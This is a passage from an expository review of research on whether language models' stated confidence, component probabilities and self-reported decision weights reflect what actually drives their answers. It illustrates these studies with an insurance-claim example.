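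Kumaran's residual analysis is meant to avoid this problem. It predicts each rating from token probability, which was the better guide to correctness in the four models that answered without written reasoning, and subtracts the prediction from the actual rating. (Here "residual" means this difference, not the gap between a stated and a computed probability.) Suppose answers with a token probability of 0.7 have an average rating of 75. An answer rated 85 then has a residual of +10, and one rated 65 has a residual of −10. If the residual contains further evidence about the truth, answers like the first should be right more often. If it reflects readiness to commit, the model should abstain more often on answers like the second, whether or not they are right.

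For these four models on two datasets, the part of the rating left after removing what it shared with token probability predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness at about chance (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from token probability what it shared with the rating, the remainder predicted both outcomes, with medians of 0.63 and 0.69. So what the stated number adds to token probability in these models seems to have little to do with whether the answer is right.

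The number could still come from an attempt to judge correctness. Suppose a model overestimates its knowledge of rivers. It will rate its answers about rivers too highly and later commit to them for the same reason. The excess in its ratings would then predict commitment but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the model was trying to estimate correctness. The residual analysis rules out random noise that affects only the rating, but it doesn't distinguish a lasting error in self-evaluation from a readiness to commit. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness would still count as confidence, and claims only that the number is organized more around commitment than around truth.

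The four reasoning models had a similar gap, with a median of 0.16. The residual test is less informative for them, because the token probability of a final answer captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

The model's activations supported the same conclusion. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe right after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, although the model hadn't yet seen the option to abstain. A probe for correctness there reached only 0.66. Kumaran also steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to token probability. The model abstained more often when steered toward low confidence. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

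### Does confidence drive the decision?

An earlier experiment, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, produced a much larger steering effect. Gemma 3 27B could choose one of four answers or an option to abstain. Without steering, it abstained on 28% of questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest toward high confidence lowered it to 7%.

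The researchers built the direction in this experiment without using stated confidence. They compared questions where the best answer was far more probable than the abstain option with questions where the two were close. Adding the direction therefore acts almost directly on the choice between answering and abstaining. The direction also had little to do with accuracy. The model got 59% of the questions it answered right under the strongest low-confidence steering and 54% under the strongest high-confidence steering, even though it answered nearly three times as many in the second case.

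That paper's evidence about the stated number is correlational. In all four models tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for token probability, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The later steering result in Gemma 4 is more direct evidence that activations related to the stated number affect behavior, but it comes from one model and 200 questions.

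### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model may contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the one it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of the question, before it answered, predicted this share with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked whether it could solve the problem.

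Each probe's weights define a direction, and cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In every layer, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04, so moving the model's activations along the confidence direction would barely change the accuracy probe's output.

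Two random directions among thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so Miao and Ungar compared larger sets of directions as well. The average angle between the sets for accuracy and confidence was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets. Probes along perpendicular directions can still give related readings. For example, both readings will fall if hard questions lower the activations along both directions. The finding shows how stated confidence can vary independently of accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

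The relationship also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar also computed the directions by subtracting average activations, as in steering. When the model only rated its confidence, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26. When the prompt asked for a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the two directions were partly opposed. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asks for the rating first, so the written solution can't have influenced the rating. The instruction to solve the problem may have been enough to cause the change.

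They argue that the model has the information but fails to use it when it writes the number. When they read each question's expected accuracy from the probe and steered the stated number toward it, calibration on mathematics problems improved greatly. If they are right, a breakdown could describe the model's internal estimate of its accuracy well and still be wrong about the number it writes.

### Components that inflate the number

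Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned, 3-billion-parameter models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer with the right one and asked the model for its confidence again. They compared activations between the two versions to estimate how much each connection in the model contributed to the high number.

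The effect depended on a small circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behavior. About 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of it, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight of the ten most important components for one set of trivia questions were also in the top ten for another set and for exam questions. Weakening the top ten improved calibration. Since the same components matter for such different questions, the preference for high numbers probably isn't a response to the details of any one question.

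A follow-up test examined what the circuit responds to. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", the near-synonym "political leader", the wrong answer "priest", and the absurd answer "board game". Over many questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered the preference for high numbers by similar amounts. The inflated confidence was specific to the answer the model had given, and whether the replacement was true made little difference.

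This applies only to the questions that Zhao and colleagues selected, where putting in the right answer lowered confidence. On other questions, doing so raised confidence through a different circuit, which shared none of its top ten components with the first. So the models did respond to the truth in some cases.

### How much the answer matters

A model's stated confidence may not even depend on the answer it is supposed to rate. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) paired each question with several answers and compared the probabilities that models gave to each possible confidence rating. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, these probabilities were usually almost the same for any two answers to a question. When blank padding replaced the answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still mostly gave high ratings.

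Seo and colleagues then trained the models to give a high rating to the right answer to a question and a low rating to a wrong answer to the same question. Afterward, the models rated blank answers much lower, and their calibration improved. Seo and colleagues conclude that ignoring the answer is a main cause of overconfidence. But the training also directly taught the models to rate wrong answers lower, which could have improved calibration whatever the original cause was.

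These results seem to conflict with the experiments on Gemma 3 27B, where scrambling the answer made confidence drop sharply, probably because the models differ. Before training, the models in *ADVICE* gave high ratings to right and wrong answers alike (AUROC 0.50 to 0.56), and a rating that hardly varies can't depend much on the answer. Gemma 3 27B was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71).

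Training text is another possible source of the number. In January 2026, Yuxi Xia, Loris Schoenegger and Benjamin Roth introduced TracVC, a method that searches a model's training data for examples related to a stated confidence and estimates their influence on it. The examples may concern the subject of the question or only express confidence. OLMo2-13B, an open model with public training data, was often influenced by expressions of confidence whose wording was unrelated to the question. The model may have partly learned how people sound when they are certain, rather than when certainty is justified. However, influence estimates are approximate and can't show that a particular example caused the model to state a confidence of 80%.

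### Self-evaluation, commitment or learned phrasing

All the experiments that read or changed activations used open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters. Larger and commercial models appear only in tests of behavior.

| Study | Models examined internally | Models tested only on behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Magistral Small 24B | none |
| Kumaran | Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | GPT-4o, Qwen 3 235B, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B |
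| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B |
| Miao and Ungar | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B | none |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | none |
| Seo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | none |

Researchers disagree about whether the number reflects the model's evaluation of its own answer, its readiness to stand by that answer, or a phrase it has learned to use. The evidence for self-evaluation is that the model stores a confidence level after answering, and token probability explains little of it. The evidence for readiness to stand by the answer is that the part token probability doesn't explain predicts the model's later decision but not whether the answer is correct. High ratings for blank answers and the results from TracVC suggest that the number is a learned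 phrase.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. It could evaluate its answer, be biased toward what it has already written, and express the result as one of a few familiar numbers. The evidence that Gemma 3 27B stores some evaluation of its answer seems strong, but it is much less certain how accurate that evaluation is.

The difference matters for a breakdown that lists only features of the case, such as the invoice, the photographs and the reporting deadline. If the number is a self-evaluation based on the file, such a list could in principle be complete, provided it describes how each item bears on the verdict, since the same invoice should raise confidence in "valid" and lower confidence in "invalid".

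If the number also reflects the model's readiness to commit, the list leaves out a factor that depends on the model rather than the claim. Suppose the evidence in the cyclist's file contributes 0.6 in log-odds, and the model's commitment to the verdict it has already given adds 0.8. The total is 1.4, so the model writes 80%, although the evidence alone supports only about 65%. A list that attributes the whole 80% to the invoice and the photographs overstates the case for paying.

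If learned phrasing sets the model's usual confidence level, most of the number belongs in the starting value, before any evidence is added. If the model writes about 75% on a typical file, for example, the features of the cyclist's claim explain only the step from 75% to 80%. A breakdown in log-odds can show this because it has a starting value, which a list of percentage shares lacks. The insurer could estimate that value by blanking out the evidence and asking again. If the model still writes "Yes, 75%", the reviewer shouldn't attribute most of its confidence to the listed factors.

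## Do a model's component probabilities add up to its stated probability?

With any commercial model, an insurer can check whether the 80% is consistent with the model's other probabilities by asking just a few more questions. Finding out what produced the 80% requires access to the model's activations.

This arithmetic check relies on the law of total probability. If exactly one of several possibilities z is true, its general form is

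P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here P(X | z) is the probability of X if z is true, and Σ means adding up over all the possibilities. Suppose the model states 80% for the cyclist's claim. In separate conversations, it gives 70% that the invoice is genuine, 90% that the claim is valid if the invoice is genuine, and 30% that it is valid if not. The parts give

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72

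The stated number is 8 percentage points higher. In log-odds, the residual is 1.386 − 0.944 = 0.442, or about 0.44.

At least one of the four numbers must be wrong, but the residual doesn't show which. The insurer could remove the residual by lowering the 80% to 72%, by raising the 70% for the invoice to 83%, or by raising the 30% to 57%. Raising only the 90% wouldn't be enough, because even 100% would bring the total to 79%.

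### Different parts, same total

Now suppose the residual is zero. The model might have given 80% for the invoice, with 90% and 40% for the claim:

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80

It might equally have given 50%, 100% and 60%:

0.50 × 1.00 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80

Both sets match the stated 80% exactly, but they lead to different probabilities once the reviewer phones the repair shop to check the invoice. If she learns that it is genuine, the claim's probability rises to 90% under the first set and 100% under the second. If she learns that it is a forgery, the probability falls to 40% under the first set and 60% under the second.

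The law of total probability gives one equation for three unknown components, so infinitely many sets of values produce the same total. For example, if the claim has an 80% chance of being valid whether or not the invoice is genuine, the total is 80% for any probability that the invoice is genuine. A match between the total and the model's stated probability therefore doesn't show which components the model used to reach its number, or that it used any.

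### Early evidence of incoherence

An early demonstration that models break the rules of probability came from Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as a day in England being rainy and being cold. The models gave separate probabilities for each event, for both together, for at least one of them, and for one without the other. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

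P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

The answers often failed the test. The more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further the sum was from zero. People's judgments show the same pattern.

A pull toward 50% would make the parts add up to more than the total. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are coherent, with 72% for "valid with a genuine invoice", 8% for "valid with a forged invoice" and 80% for "valid". If every answer moves a fifth of the way toward 50%, the model reports 67.6%, 16.4% and 74%. The two parts now add up to 84%, ten points more than the reported total. Zhu and Griffiths favor a similar explanation, that a prior expectation shifts every answer, though they accept that random noise in the answers could produce a similar pattern. The larger models deviated less from coherence, but none was fully coherent.

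### Potash's test of seven models

That study used simple events named in the prompt. A claim file is harder, because the model has to judge from the documents whether the invoice is genuine. Potash tested this case in October 2026 on seven recent models, with four families of items.

In one family, several sources report on a claim, and the model must judge from their track records whether a source is careful or careless. In another, an inspection log gives clues to which of three faults a machine has. In the third, the model sees a table of counts, for example of batteries from two production lines, and must say what would happen if someone charged a battery in a particular way, whichever line it came from. In the last, a claim is true only if all its sub-claims are true, and sources of varying reliability report on the sub-claims.

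For example, one item asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year, given conflicting reports from three sources. The correct probability that one of these sources, a gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The total is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.029 + 0.278 = 0.307

The model receives the records but not these figures, and it answers five questions in separate calls: the probability that the plant will close, the probability that the gazette is careful, the probability that it is careless, and the probability of closure in each of those two cases. Potash kept only items where the correct conditional probabilities differ by at least 0.10 to 0.15 and the other correct probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Without these limits, a model could pass because the source hardly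 mattered or because every answer was close to 0 or 1.

Most families come in two versions. The full version states every rate the model needs, such as "correct 85% of the time", so the model can calculate the answer. The qualitative version uses words like "usually", so the model has to choose its own numbers.

| Model | Mean residual (log-odds) | Mean residual (percentage points) | Rewording noise (log-odds) | Persistent incoherence (log-odds) |
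|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The mean residuals range from 0.08 to 0.37 log-odds, ignoring sign. By this measure, the best models are close to coherent, and the 0.44 residual in the insurance example would be large for them.

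The averages hide big differences between items. On the full versions of the source and fault items, every model's mean residual was at most 0.055. On the qualitative items with several sub-claims, the mean residual reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Insurance files are probably most like these qualitative items, since they describe the evidence in words and a valid claim usually has to meet several conditions.

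More reasoning didn't seem to make models more coherent. The two most coherent models used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, a model's answers were neither more nor less coherent with the wording that led it to reason more.

### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

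A residual can come from unstable answers or inconsistent judgments. To separate the two, Potash worded some items three ways: "What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...".

Suppose the residuals for one claim are +0.4, −0.5 and +0.1. They average zero, so the model is unstable on this claim but shows no consistent disagreement between its total and its parts. If the residuals for another claim are +0.6, +0.4 and +0.5, asking again won't remove the disagreement. Even a coherent model would rarely average exactly zero over three wordings, so Potash subtracts the noise that is left:

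persistent incoherence² = average of (mean residual of each item)² − noise² / 3

The noise is the typical spread between wordings, and the 3 is there because each mean covers three wordings.

Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, 0.26, and similar noise. But Gemini's persistent incoherence is 0.28, while GLM's is 0.11, which chance could produce. Averaging over several wordings would therefore help more with GLM than with Gemini. Persistent incoherence was clearly above zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, and it was small for GPT-6.1 Sol. These estimates are rough because they come from 57 items. They also give extra weight to a few large residuals, which is how DeepSeek's persistent incoherence can exceed its mean residual.

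Haiku's stated totals tended to be higher than its component probabilities implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower. But most of the persistent incoherence in both models varied from item to item, so an insurer can't fix it by adding a constant to every answer.

### Why residuals go with errors

Potash's items have known answers, so he could also measure how far each stated total was from the true probability. In every model, larger residuals went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Gemini's stated totals were off by an average of 0.41 log-odds when the residual was at most 0.1, and by 1.68 when it was above 0.5.

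Part of this correlation is mechanical. The residual is the stated total minus the computed total, so it equals the stated total's error minus the computed total's error. In the insurance example, the stated total is 80% and the computed total is 72%, a difference of 0.44 in log-odds. Whatever the true probability is, the sizes of the two errors must add up to at least 0.44. If the true probability is 76%, each total is off by a little over 0.2. If it is 80%, the stated total is right and the error is entirely in the component probabilities.

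The error of the stated total therefore appears on both sides of the correlation. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the size of the residual would correlate at about 0.46 with the size of the stated total's error for this reason alone. The errors in Potash's test probably weren't independent. A model that takes "usually" to mean 95% when the word means 75% may make the same mistake in the total and in the parts, and the shared mistake cancels out of the residual. So 0.46 is only a rough benchmark, but correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 can arise without a deeper link between coherence and accuracy.

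The residual is still a useful warning, because it sets a minimum for the combined error even when the truth is unknown. But a reviewer can't use it to decide which number to trust, because the more accurate number differed between models. When the residual was above 0.5, the computed total was closer to the truth than the stated probability on 64% of items for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Over all items, the computed total was closer less than half the time for every model, which matters for systems that calculate the final number from its parts.

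In one battery item, the error was clearly in the total. The item asked for the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, regardless of its production line. DeepSeek answered 67%, which is the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from the better line. The component probabilities it gave were all correct and combined to give the right answer, about 60%.

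### Asking for each part separately

Asking for each probability in a separate call prevents a model from choosing component probabilities to fit its stated probability. If the model in the insurance example could see its other answers of 80%, 70% and 90%, it could remove the residual by answering 57% for a claim with a forged invoice, regardless of what the file showed.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the effect of asking separate questions. They asked models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. They quantified incoherence as the profit someone could guarantee by placing a set of bets, called a Dutch book, against the model's probabilities. In one case, a model gave 40.0% to a small loss, 38.3% to a small gain and 81.7% to one or the other. A bettor who buys the first two bets and sells the third makes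 about 3.3 points whatever the stock does.

GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were slightly but measurably incoherent when it was asked about each of 14 events in a separate conversation. The incoherence almost disappeared when all 14 were in one prompt, but rose sharply when the user added that their gut feeling was around 70%. An insurer should therefore leave the stated 80% out of the prompt when it asks the model about the invoice.

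Seeing related questions together may also improve a model's judgment. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked Gemma 2 9B about dice. When one prompt contained both an event and its opposite and the model could reason before answering, the two probabilities almost always added up to 100%, and the average squared error fell from 0.09 to 0.07. The change could be due to the reasoning instead of the pairing. An insurer might ask related questions together to get the best estimate, but it should ask them separately to test the model's consistency.

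Models differ in how much their answers change when related questions are grouped in one request. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Putting ten related questions in one request changed Jev's answers no more than repeating a request did. Its answers were still incoherent, because its probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied, added up to 114% on average instead of 100%.

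### Conjunctions and dependent factors

When a policy pays only if several conditions hold, each probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier ones:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

A common mistake is to multiply P(A) by P(B) instead, which is correct only if the two are independent. Suppose the invoice has a 90% chance of being genuine. If it is genuine, the photographs have a 93% chance of fitting the cyclist's account, and if it is forged they have a 13% chance, since someone who invents a repair will often lack suitable photographs. Overall, the photographs have an 85% chance of fitting:

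0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.13 = 0.837 + 0.013 = 0.85

The probability that the invoice is genuine and the photographs fit is 0.90 × 0.93 = 0.837. A reviewer who multiplies 0.90 by 0.85 gets 0.765. If the model's stated probability is 84%, it is coherent with its components, but the reviewer's mistake makes it look wrong by almost half a unit of log-odds.

If she has only the 90% and the 85%, she can still work out limits on the probability that both conditions hold. It can't be more than 85%, the probability of the less likely condition, or less than 75%, because the two conditions' chances of failing add up to 25%. Any stated probability from 75% to 85% is therefore consistent with the parts, and any other is incoherent.

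Two outcomes together can't be more probable than either one alone, but GPT-5 sometimes breaks this limit. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked GPT-5 how likely each candidate was to win certain states, and pairs of states, in the 2020 US election. In 18.8% of its answers about two outcomes together, GPT-5 gave the pair a higher probability than at least one of the outcomes alone. People did this in 58.5% of their answers. GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a single state added up to almost exactly 100%. However, it had access to its seven most recent answers, which may have made consistency easier.

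Matta and colleagues used the correct product in a test of questions that take two steps to answer. Stated confidence differed from the product by only 0.06 on average, while confidence based on agreement among sampled answers differed by 0.26. But the stated numbers were this close only because most were near 100%. When the same model rated different answers to one question, at most one of which could be right, it gave near certainty to several of them, and the sum of its confidences differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

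### Recovering coherent probabilities from embeddings

A model's activations might contain more coherent probabilities than the ones it writes. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths looked for them in Gemma 2 9B's embeddings, by which they mean the last layer's activations at the end of a question. They used 1,728 questions about dice, each with a question about the opposite event, and trained a small network in two alternating steps:

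1. The network compresses an embedding into ten numbers and learns to rebuild the embedding from them.
2. It reverses the sign of the first number, keeps the other nine, and learns to produce the embedding of the opposite question.

If the second step succeeds, the first number should behave like log-odds, which also change sign for the opposite event. The network never receives the true probabilities or the ones the model writes.

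On 480 new questions, the sum of the written probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by 14 points on average, compared with 4 points for the recovered probabilities. The recovered probabilities weren't more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.10 compared with 0.09 for the written ones. Dividing each pair of written probabilities by its sum was simpler and reduced the gap to 0.2 points, but it didn't improve accuracy either. The recovery method covers only opposites, and Zhu and colleagues leave rules that involve conditional probabilities to future work, so it can't yet repair the component probabilities in the insurance example.

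Removing incoherence is guaranteed to improve the probabilities taken together, but not necessarily the one a reviewer cares about. In the earlier case, the model gave 80% to "valid" and 70% to "invalid". Subtracting 25 points from each gives 55% and 45%, which add up to 100%. The sum of the two squared errors then falls from 0.53 to 0.405 if the claim is valid, and from 0.73 to 0.605 if it is invalid. But if the claim is valid, the 55% is further from the truth than the original 80%.

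### What a reviewer can do with a residual

A single residual of 0.44 could easily be noise. In Potash's test, the typical noise between wordings was 0.5 or more for four of the seven models. The reviewer should therefore ask each question in several wordings. If the residual persists across wordings, the stated 80% and the component probabilities can't all be right, and she has a reason to check the file herself.

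A small residual is weaker evidence that the numbers are right. When the residual was at most 0.1, the stated totals in Potash's test still had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. On the qualitative items, some of this error comes from how a model translates words into numbers. In an extreme example from Li and colleagues, a system that always gives 1/3 to each of three possible labels and 2/3 to its opposite passes all their checks, even though its answers contain no information about the case.

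Coherence may be more useful for choosing a model. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. Those rankings are based on averages over many stock forecasts, so the reviewer can't use them to judge whether the 80% for this cyclist is right.

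## Can a model report how much weight it gave each factor?

Instead of probabilities, the insurer's model might explain its 80% with weights, such as 40 for the invoice and 60 for the reporting date. The arithmetic check doesn't apply to these reported weights, but the insurer can compare them with fitted weights, which are estimated from the model's decisions on many files.

### Fitting weights to decisions

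Suppose the insurer writes 400 fictional claims. Half have an itemized invoice and half have an invoice that shows only the total. Within each half, the cyclist reported the accident within a day in 100 files and after three weeks in the other 100. Names, places and bicycles vary at random. The model gives these verdicts:

| Invoice | Accident reported | "Valid" verdicts | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
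| Total only | after three weeks | 20 of 100 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Total only | within a day | 50 of 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Itemized | after three weeks | 80 of 100 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Itemized | within a day | 94 of 100 | 15.7 | 2.75 |

Logistic regression looks for the three numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂ that best reproduce these results in the formula

log-odds of "valid" = b₀ + b₁ × itemized invoice + b₂ × prompt report

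Each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The best values are about −1.4, 2.8 and 1.4. The invoice therefore counts about twice as much as the reporting date, so the reported weights of 40 and 60 are in the wrong order.

The formula assumes that a prompt report adds the same amount regardless of the invoice. Here it adds 1.39 with one kind of invoice and 1.36 with the other, so the assumption holds. If a prompt report mattered only when the invoice was poor, no single weight could describe its effect.

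The insurer has to vary the factors independently. In real files, poor invoices may usually come with late reports, and then the regression can't separate their effects on the model. The weight also depends on the length of the delay. The weight of 1.4 is for a delay of three weeks, and a delay of three days would probably have a smaller one. If the model reported its weights on the assumption of a three-day delay, they could be accurate and still differ from the regression's.

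Researchers usually measure the match with a correlation, which is 1 if the reported weights rise exactly in line with the fitted ones and 0 if the two are unrelated. With only two factors, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so studies use more factors and many kinds of decision.

### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists used this method on people decades before anyone applied it to language models. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) lists it as "policy capturing" among the regression approaches to decision-making.

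Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality-test scores and stockbrokers judged shares from figures such as the earnings ratio. The experts then said how much they had relied on each score or figure. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between these reported weights and the weights fitted to the experts' judgments, though almost all also found some agreement.

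Nisbett and Wilson doubted that the agreement came from self-observation. They argued that people explain their judgments by picking causes that seem plausible. Clinicians learn in training that a high score on the schizophrenia scale points to severe illness, so they could probably state fairly accurate weights before seeing any patients. To test for this, a researcher could ask clinicians what weights the average clinician uses. Clinicians' reports of their own weights would be evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that they were more accurate than those guesses.

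The same objection applies to language models, whose training text probably includes a lot about how insurers assess claims. A model could name the invoice because claims manuals mention it, regardless of what determines its own verdicts.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this control in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The researchers then showed each participant's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for guessing the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants knew something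 about their own weights that the choices and general knowledge didn't reveal.

These correlations surprised 147 decision scientists, who had predicted 0.44 on average for the homes. Morris and colleagues argue that work from the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's insight because it assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes. In their own studies only 40% of participants weighed them all, and about half of those choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

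Other recent results are less favorable. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), people chose among fictional schools and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlations were between 0.34 and 0.54. The stated weights would have led to a different school in 16% to 21% of the choices.

A correlation of 0.54 understates the accuracy of the stated weights, because the fitted weights they are compared with contain estimation error. Cash and Oppenheimer measured the effect of this error by simulating participants who followed their stated weights exactly. The correlation for these simulated participants was only 0.77 to 0.79, so a person with perfect self-knowledge would probably have done no better.

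### Instilling weights by fine-tuning

Plunkett and colleagues addressed the plausibility problem by giving models weights that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between two apartments. Each decision involved five attributes, and every attribute got a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

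The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 example choices per character. The examples showed the two options and the choice, but never the weights.
2. Each model made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers fitted weights to these choices by logistic regression. The fitted weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely adopted them.
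3. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The researchers averaged ten reports per character.

The reported weights correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have inferred the weights from their own earlier choices, because they made the choices and reported the weights in separate conversations.

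The original models, without fine-tuning, gave reports that correlated with these fitted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. This rules out common-sense guessing as the explanation for the fine-tuned models' accuracy. It doesn't show that the original models can't report their own weights, because their reports were compared with the fine-tuned models' weights, which the original models had never used.

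Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

A last experiment tested native weights, which a model uses without any training on the decision. The models chose on behalf of 100 characters, for example deciding which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. Before the models were trained to report their weights, their reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.46 and 0.40. After training, the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.70, although the training had included none of these characters.

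| Decision-maker | Decisions | Correlation | After training in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Morris and colleagues) | homes | 0.80 and 0.86 | not tested |
| People (Morris and colleagues) | films | 0.57 | not tested |
| People (Cash and Oppenheimer) | schools | 0.34 to 0.54 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | instilled weights | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | instilled weights | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | native weights | 0.46 | 0.71 |
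| GPT-4o-mini | native weights | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the studies calculated their correlations differently. Morris and colleagues calculated one for each person across nine attributes, so people could score well by knowing that size mattered more to them than decor. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated one for each attribute across people, which is a harder test because participants had to know whether they cared about graduation rates more than other people did. Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the attributes of all the characters.

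The native result is also more open to Nisbett and Wilson's objection than the instilled one. Common sense is a good guide to what people want from a cereal, and a model could use it both to choose and to report its weights. Training might have helped the model apply common sense to the −100 to +100 scale, for instance if the model learned that a negative weight means "less is better".

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, even for the instilled weights. The fine-tuning that trained a model to choose low ceilings may also have trained it to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. This would matter little to the insurer as long as the description stayed accurate, but it would matter if later training changed the model's choices without changing its description of them.

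### Naming the most important factor

Someone reviewing a single case may care less about a full set of weights than about which factor mattered most. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested whether models can name that factor. The study used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning, for a total of eight settings.

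The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. In every problem, each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model answered in a single line with its choice and the attribute that mattered most, such as "A. Safety."

For each setting and theme, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems and used it to predict the choices on 100 others. They calculated each attribute's contribution by multiplying its weight by the difference between the options' levels on that attribute. The fitted driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice.

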